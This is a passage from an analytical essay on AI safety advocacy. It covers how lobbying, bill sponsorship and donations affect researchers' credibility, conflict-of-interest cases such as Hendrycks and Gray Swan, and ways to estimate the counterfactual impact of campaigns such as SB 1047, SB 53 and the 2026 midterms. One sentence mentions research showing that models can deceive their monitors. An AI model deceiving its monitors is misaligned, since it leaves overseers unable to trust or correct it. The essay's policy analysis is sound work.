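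The experiments are more useful for identifying risky acts than for predicting how much trust an AI researcher would lose. They measured how ordinary people reacted to a stranger after a minute or two of reading, whereas a congressional staffer may meet a researcher several times. The researcher's peers also matter, since lawmakers may ask them for a second opinion. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats losing credibility with colleagues and losing it with the public as separate worries.

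### From testimony to campaign donations

Donner proposed a scale for scientists' public statements, on which risk rises as a statement depends more on the speaker's values. The table applies the idea to AI researchers.

| Kind of act | What the researcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Reports findings and how uncertain they are | Testimony to Congress about what AI models can do |
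| Recommending | Supports a policy but no particular bill | Signing the 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause |
| Lobbying | Asks lawmakers to pass, reject or change legislation | Geoffrey Hinton's endorsement of SB 1047, or the CAIS Action Fund's sponsorship of it |
| Electioneering | Helps or opposes a candidate | Michael Cohen's $500,000 gift to a Public First super PAC |

The heads of two research institutes, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified at a House Science Committee hearing in June 2023. Witnesses at such hearings can easily move from informing to recommending. A witness may describe what a model can do and then have to answer when a member asks what Congress should do about it.

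A researcher who sponsors a bill has to defend every clause, including compromises they accepted for political reasons, while one who only endorses it can support the general aim and criticize the details.

Donating to a super PAC is the form of advocacy most like *Nature*'s endorsement. One person's donation attracts less attention than a famous journal's editorial, but it is on the public record, so an opponent can look it up before a hearing.

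Whether an activity legally counts as lobbying is a poor guide to whether it will hurt an organization's research credibility. In April 2024, more than 80 organizations, including universities and research laboratories, signed a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists that asked Congress to fund AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Asking for money in a spending bill is lobbying, but it is unlikely to make a laboratory look partisan.

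### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The field's best-known conflict of interest involved Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the state Assembly. Three days after the launch, Pirate Wires (2024) argued that Gray Swan's tools seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require, so Hendrycks could profit from a law his own organization was promoting.

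Gray Swan (2024) responded within a week, saying that it took no position on SB 1047 and would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements or become a compliance auditor. Hendrycks gave up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million.

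That is strong evidence that money was not his main motive. He also told TIME that he held no equity in Elon Musk's company xAI, which he advised on safety, and took a salary of $1 a year. But his critics still had a fair point. His new company could change its plans, and its promise not to sell audits came only after the criticism. A legislator considering the bill's audit rules that spring would have wanted to know that the head of CAIS was starting a company in a related business.

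Fortune (2024) was still recounting the accusation that November, after Hendrycks had sold the stake. He would have had a better defense if he had disclosed the stake, or given it up, when his group began promoting the bill.

### RAND and the House Science Committee

In December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about research funding at its new AI Safety Institute, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They criticized AI safety research for self-referential findings, a lack of rigorous critique and disagreement over basic definitions, as summarized in COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*.

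Press coverage focused on RAND. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that RAND played an important part in shaping President Biden's executive order on AI, which directed NIST to work out how to test AI models. RAND also took money from Open Philanthropy. In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, an unnamed AI policy professional asked how RAND could take that money and still get government funding. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process for supporting research.

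RAND's head had testified to the same committee six months earlier. Members evidently saw no contradiction in asking for RAND's expertise and later questioning how NIST chose whom to fund. Outside review and open competition for grants could answer their complaints about the quality of the research, but staying out of policy would not have. Jay Obernolte, one of the six, later co-wrote the Great American AI Act, so his doubts about the research did not stop him from supporting frontier AI rules.

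### Signing a letter or staying neutral

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, was among the signatories of ARI's September 2026 letter asking the Senate for compulsory evaluations. *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* lists testing models before release and consulting for their developers among the group's activities. FAR.AI may therefore have had a financial interest in the law it was requesting, since compulsory evaluations could bring it work.

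FAR.AI has rules that limit this conflict. In *We are committed to transparency*, it caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10 percent of the total and promises to disclose the actual share. It also keeps the right to publish what it learns, except confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted that right. Its published policies cover consulting, bribery, whistleblowers and employment but not lobbying, so outsiders cannot tell how FAR.AI decides which letters to sign.

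An organization can instead decline to take a position and let its staff speak for themselves. Gray Swan did this with SB 1047, saying that employees could share their views but did not speak for the company. The arrangement is less convincing when one of the company's advisers is among the bill's best-known supporters.

Governor Newsom's working group, which took no position on any bill, is a better example. Newsom would have found it harder to dismiss advice from a group he had appointed than from a bill's sponsor. But because the group was neutral, anyone could use its report, including opponents of SB 53.

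### The case for speaking out

Many researchers don't consider silence neutral. If independent experts say nothing about a bill, legislators will still hear from the companies it would regulate, and the existing rules will probably stay in place. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* adds that scientists who consider a threat extreme may risk their credibility as much by failing to advocate as by advocating. People may reasonably doubt that a researcher expects a catastrophe if the researcher won't support any measure to prevent it.

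Thürmer and colleagues report that 54 percent of people across the 68 countries surveyed by Cologna (2025) supported advocacy by scientists, while 20 percent opposed it. They also cite a survey in which 51 percent of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. Safety groups need Republican votes, but only 35 percent of Republicans agreed, compared with 67 percent of Democrats.

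These are good reasons to warn about a danger, but weaker reasons to endorse a particular bill. A researcher who shows that models can deceive their monitors has no special knowledge of whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. Exaggerating is also risky, because a warning that proves too strong makes the next one less believable.

*Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* argues that experts should be open about their value judgments and uncertainties so that they don't take too much power from elected officials. For example, a researcher could tell a committee what the tests found, how likely they think a disaster is, and why they consider that risk unacceptable. A senator could then accept the findings and still disagree about the law.

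### Comparing the safeguards

Setting up separate organizations for research and lobbying solves a legal problem, but it does less to protect a group's reputation. CAIS and its Action Fund were separate, yet critics of SB 1047 treated them as one operation because Hendrycks led the research center. Claiming to act in a personal capacity has the same weakness. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, the forum used to be part of FAR.AI, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board in a personal capacity, a distinction few outsiders will remember when they see his name.

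Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort and lets readers make up their own minds, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A researcher with a stake in an auditing company could go further by leaving the audit clauses of a bill to colleagues, or by selling the stake, as Hendrycks did. Small groups may find recusal difficult because the person with the conflict is often the one who knows most about the subject.

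Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data, protects the findings. Zhang preregistered the *Nature* experiment with a planned sample of 4,000. When 4,260 responses came in, Zhang reported the difference and showed that the first 4,000 gave nearly the same results. An AI evaluator could announce in advance what score would count as dangerous, to guard against accusations that it moved the threshold to help a bill. Preregistration does not stop researchers from choosing only questions likely to produce alarming answers.

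Publishing inconvenient results is the most persuasive safeguard because the results can hurt the advocate's own campaign. If a group that campaigns for compulsory testing reports that a new model failed to help with bioweapons, its opponents can quote the result against the campaign. But legislators have more reason to believe the group when it reports that another model is dangerous.

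## Measuring whether advocacy changed anything

Advocacy groups tend to report the meetings they held, the bills that passed and the candidates who won. Meetings are outputs, or things the group does, while new laws and election results are outcomes, or changes the group wanted. A campaign's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Donors want to know that difference, but nobody can observe it, because only one of the two scenarios takes place.

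An advocacy group can do a lot of work, or see the outcome it wanted, while having little or no impact. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held 406 meetings with congressional staffers but never found a sponsor for its bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously and might well have passed without that support. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans. White reports that the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, a good year for Democrats, but he won.

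### The cost of a law-year

One way to estimate a campaign's value is to multiply three numbers: the change in the law's chance of passing, the number of years by which the campaign brings the law forward, and the value of having the law for one year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group spends $4 million campaigning for a state bill that requires outside audits of frontier developers. The bill has a 22 percent chance of passing without the campaign and a 30 percent chance with it. If it fails, the legislature will pass the same law two years later. The campaign's expected gain is therefore 0.08 × 2, or 0.16 years of audits, which works out to $25 million per year of audits. The campaign is worth funding for a donor who values a year of audits at more than that.

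The result changes a great deal with small changes in the inputs.

| Assumption | Added chance | Years gained | Cost per expected law-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 points | 2 | $25 million |
| Volunteers' time adds $2 million to the cost | 8 points | 2 | $37.5 million |
| The campaign moves fewer votes | 2 points | 2 | $100 million |
| The law would have come six months later anyway | 8 points | 0.5 | $100 million |
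| Fewer votes and only six months gained | 2 points | 0.5 | $400 million |
| More votes, and a longer wait without the campaign | 16 points | 4 | $6.25 million |

The best and worst cases differ by a factor of 64, and well-informed people could disagree by that much about a real bill. The vote won't resolve their disagreement, since the bill could pass or fail whether its chance was 22 or 30 percent. To tell those two chances apart by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 470 similar bills with such a campaign and another 470 without one.

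The value of a law-year is even harder to estimate. A law-year is worth $10 million if audits reduce the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 1 in 100,000, and $100 million if they reduce it by 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The calculation is still useful for identifying the assumption behind a disagreement, but donors have reason to distrust anyone who offers a single answer.

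### Research on lobbying

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied 98 issues in Washington and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns did not change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007) describes the data, which cover a random selection of issues and include more than 300 interviews and information on more than 1,200 organizations.

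Money appears to have little effect in these results, partly because rich groups tend to attract rich opponents. A side with far more resources than its opponents did better, especially if it was defending the existing policy. Presidents mattered more than lobbyists. When the administration defended the existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years fell from 24 percent to 6 percent. For a safety group in Washington, the White House's position may therefore matter more than the industry's budget.

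Comparing groups' spending with legislative outcomes can mislead, because groups may spend the most on the fights they expect to lose. Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments that choose at random which legislators a campaign contacts.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors get meetings with more senior officials. CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. The email called the members "local campaign donors" for a random third of the offices and "local constituents" for the rest. Those described as donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5 percent of cases, compared with 2.4 percent for those described as constituents. The same share of legislators in each group cosponsored the bill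 during the study, but only nine did so in total, too few to show whether better access changes what legislators do.

Information from lobbyists seems to have less effect than many people assume. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators facts about pending bills or budget items, and legislators' public support did not rise significantly in any of the experiments. In one experiment, a legislative staffer also gave the same kind of briefing on veterans' bills. Legislators cosponsored the bills in 26.7 percent of those cases, compared with 16.3 percent when nobody briefed them and 13.5 percent when the lobbyist did. Adjusting for differences between the bills shrank the staffer's effect to about 4 percentage points.

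Three of these experiments relied on emails and counted only tweets, so they are a poor test of a lobbyist who works with the same office for years. They do suggest that a safety group should try to get its facts to committee staff, whom legislators may trust more than they trust the group.

Constituents have had more influence in experiments. In New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces randomly chose which of 120 state legislators its supporters would email. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020) reports that the emails had a significant effect on two important votes. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on an effective altruism forum, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from an average of only three emails per legislator.

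In Michigan, researchers had constituents call randomly chosen legislators about an anti-bullying bill. Bergan (2015), who helped run the experiment, reports that these legislators were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. Legislators assigned 22 calls responded about as much as those assigned 65.

Bergan expects smaller effects on prominent, polarizing issues, and frontier AI has become much more prominent than school bullying was. Sending more messages may not help either. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which message volume did not affect their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. A group with 25,000 petition signatures might do better to find three constituents to contact each undecided legislator.

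The post on writing to representatives also uses the two experiments to estimate the cost of changing the result of one vote. For California's legislature, the median estimate is $3.1 million, with a 90 percent range of $220,000 to $27 million. For Congress, the median is $58 million and the range is $4 million to $500 million. The author would probably pay $58 million for a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but doesn't consider it an obvious choice. The top of each range is more than 100 times the bottom, and the whole model is based on one bill in each of two states.

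### Did the SB 1047 campaign cause SB 53?

Researchers can use process tracing to study a case like California's 2024 session, which they can't rerun without SB 1047. They reconstruct the decisions that led to a single result and look for evidence they would expect under one explanation but not under its rivals.

| Explanation | Documents that would support it | Documents that would count against it |
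|---|---|---|
| The campaign led to SB 53, because Newsom created the working group in response to SB 1047 | Memos from September 2024 in which his staff propose the group as an answer to the bill's supporters | A plan for the same group from before the bill |
| More capable models and the companies' own safety frameworks would have produced a disclosure law anyway | Drafts of such a law by legislators who had no part in SB 1047 | Records showing that neither the governor's office nor other legislators were considering one |
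| The industry accepted a weak law to head off stricter ones | Company emails from mid-2025 that call SB 53 preferable to New York's bill | Instructions to lobbyists to seek a veto until the end |

The public record best supports the first explanation. Newsom announced the advisory group the day he vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener based SB 53 on the group's report, and two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53. It seems unlikely that California would have passed SB 53 in 2025 without the earlier fight over SB 1047.

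Without the campaign, California might still have passed some disclosure law by about 2027. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, the European Union had published its code of practice and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act. The New York bill is weaker evidence, because it resembled SB 1047 so closely that it might not have existed without it. Weakening SB 53 may also have helped it pass. Anthropic endorsed the bill after late amendments had weakened it, but trade groups representing other developers asked for a veto. The campaign probably brought a law forward by a year or more, though the record doesn't allow a more precise estimate.

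Wiener published his outline in September 2023 and might have gone ahead without the sponsors, so their own impact is a separate question. Dated drafts and emails between his office and the sponsors would show who proposed the bill's main provisions and whether he ever considered dropping it. If he was determined to act, he deserves most of the credit, and the sponsors' donors paid mainly for a better text and a larger coalition.

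### What the 2026 midterms can show

After the November elections, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. According to White, crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. Across those twelve races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

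But Gage warns that the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of the Democratic wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that public anger at data centers helped shape important races. It could have done so without any super PAC's advertisements. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), written for the Center for AI Safety, calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though the center had good reason to claim a victory.

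Earlier research also gives reason to doubt that advertisements decided many races in November. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. Their meta-analysis of earlier studies suggested that contact in the last two months persuades about one voter in 800, or at most one in 175. Earlier contact sometimes worked, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns did better in ballot measures, where they gained about 3 points on average, and in primaries, where the estimates varied widely. There was less evidence on television and online advertising than on mail, calls and canvassing.

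Advertisements can briefly change whom people support. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which campaigns showed 617 advertisements to more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement immediately changed support by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, and by 1.2 to 2.3 points in lower-level races in 2020 and 2018. The researchers expect much smaller effects outside a survey. AI super PACs were therefore more likely to change results in the primaries, where they spent most of their money, than in November.

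A fairer study of 2026 would compare the Republicans whom AI groups attacked with similar Republicans whom they did not. It would match the races by party lean, incumbency, other outside spending and forecasts made before the AI groups began spending. If the attacked Republicans did 7 points worse than their party had in 2024, and the matched group did 6 points worse, the advertisements would account for about 1 point of the drop and the national swing for most of the rest. Even this comparison could overstate the advertisements' effect, because the groups may have picked races in which private polls already showed the Republican losing.

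In 2028 a super PAC could avoid that bias by pairing up 40 similar districts and flipping a coin to decide which district in each pair gets its advertisements. But if results typically differ from the forecasts by 4 points, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 3.5 points or more, and the earlier research suggests the effect would probably be smaller. Randomly assigning mail or canvassing across thousands of precincts would give a more precise estimate.

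Neither design would measure the effect on other politicians, which is part of what both sides are paying for. To measure that, researchers would have to track whether legislators change their positions on AI bills after a colleague in a similar seat comes under attack.

### When a campaign does harm

The simple calculation leaves out the possibility that a campaign makes things worse. A campaign can provoke a richer opponent, as Anthropic's support for state AI laws may have helped provoke Leading the Future. Suppose the hypothetical audit campaign also adds 2 percentage points to the chance that a provoked industry wins a federal ban on such laws, which would eliminate ten law-years. The expected loss is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 law-years. That exceeds the campaign's gain of 0.16, so the campaign would do net harm even though it made the bill more likely to pass.

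A campaign can also turn AI safety into one party's cause. Almost all of the populist groups' attacks in 2026 targeted Republicans, and a contested bill in the next Senate will need Republican votes. The damage would appear years later as lost votes on a bill, so a group that counts only the candidates it defeated would miss it.

The third danger is that a weak law becomes the standard. New York's experience supports this fear, since the industry could ask the state to adopt the milder text of California's law. But Illinois then required audits, which both states had left out. A campaign for a modest law should at least consider the chance that the law will delay a stronger one.

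### How funders judge advocacy groups

The best-documented assessments of AI safety advocacy groups cover management and outputs, and none includes an estimate of how much a group changed the odds of a law passing. Several people familiar with CAIP's funding mostly blamed the group's own mistakes for its closure, and the post on ControlAI compared how fast groups gained parliamentary supporters. Both are worth checking, but a well-run group with many supporters may still have no effect on the law.

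The former CAIP employee's complaint that funders judge advocacy more strictly than research has some merit, because a policy paper's effect on legislation is at least as hard to trace as a lobbyist's. Advocates' own accounts aren't enough to establish an effect. Magee's education group, 50CAN, credits its campaigns with more than 100 policy victories, but that count doesn't show that the campaigns caused them. Magee's review also concludes that grassroots lobbying works, based on experiments, which are better evidence, but it came out before Camp and colleagues published their null results.

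A funder could get better evidence by asking for forecasts before a campaign begins. The advocacy group and several outsiders, preferably including an opponent of the bill, would each write down the bill's chance of passing with and without the grant, and name the legislators they expect the campaign to persuade. After the vote, an evaluator could interview those legislators' staff. Over a few dozen grants, the funder would learn whether bills with a forecast of 30 percent pass about 30 percent of the time. To test the forecasts of what would happen without a grant, it would also have to track bills whose campaigns it chose not to fund.
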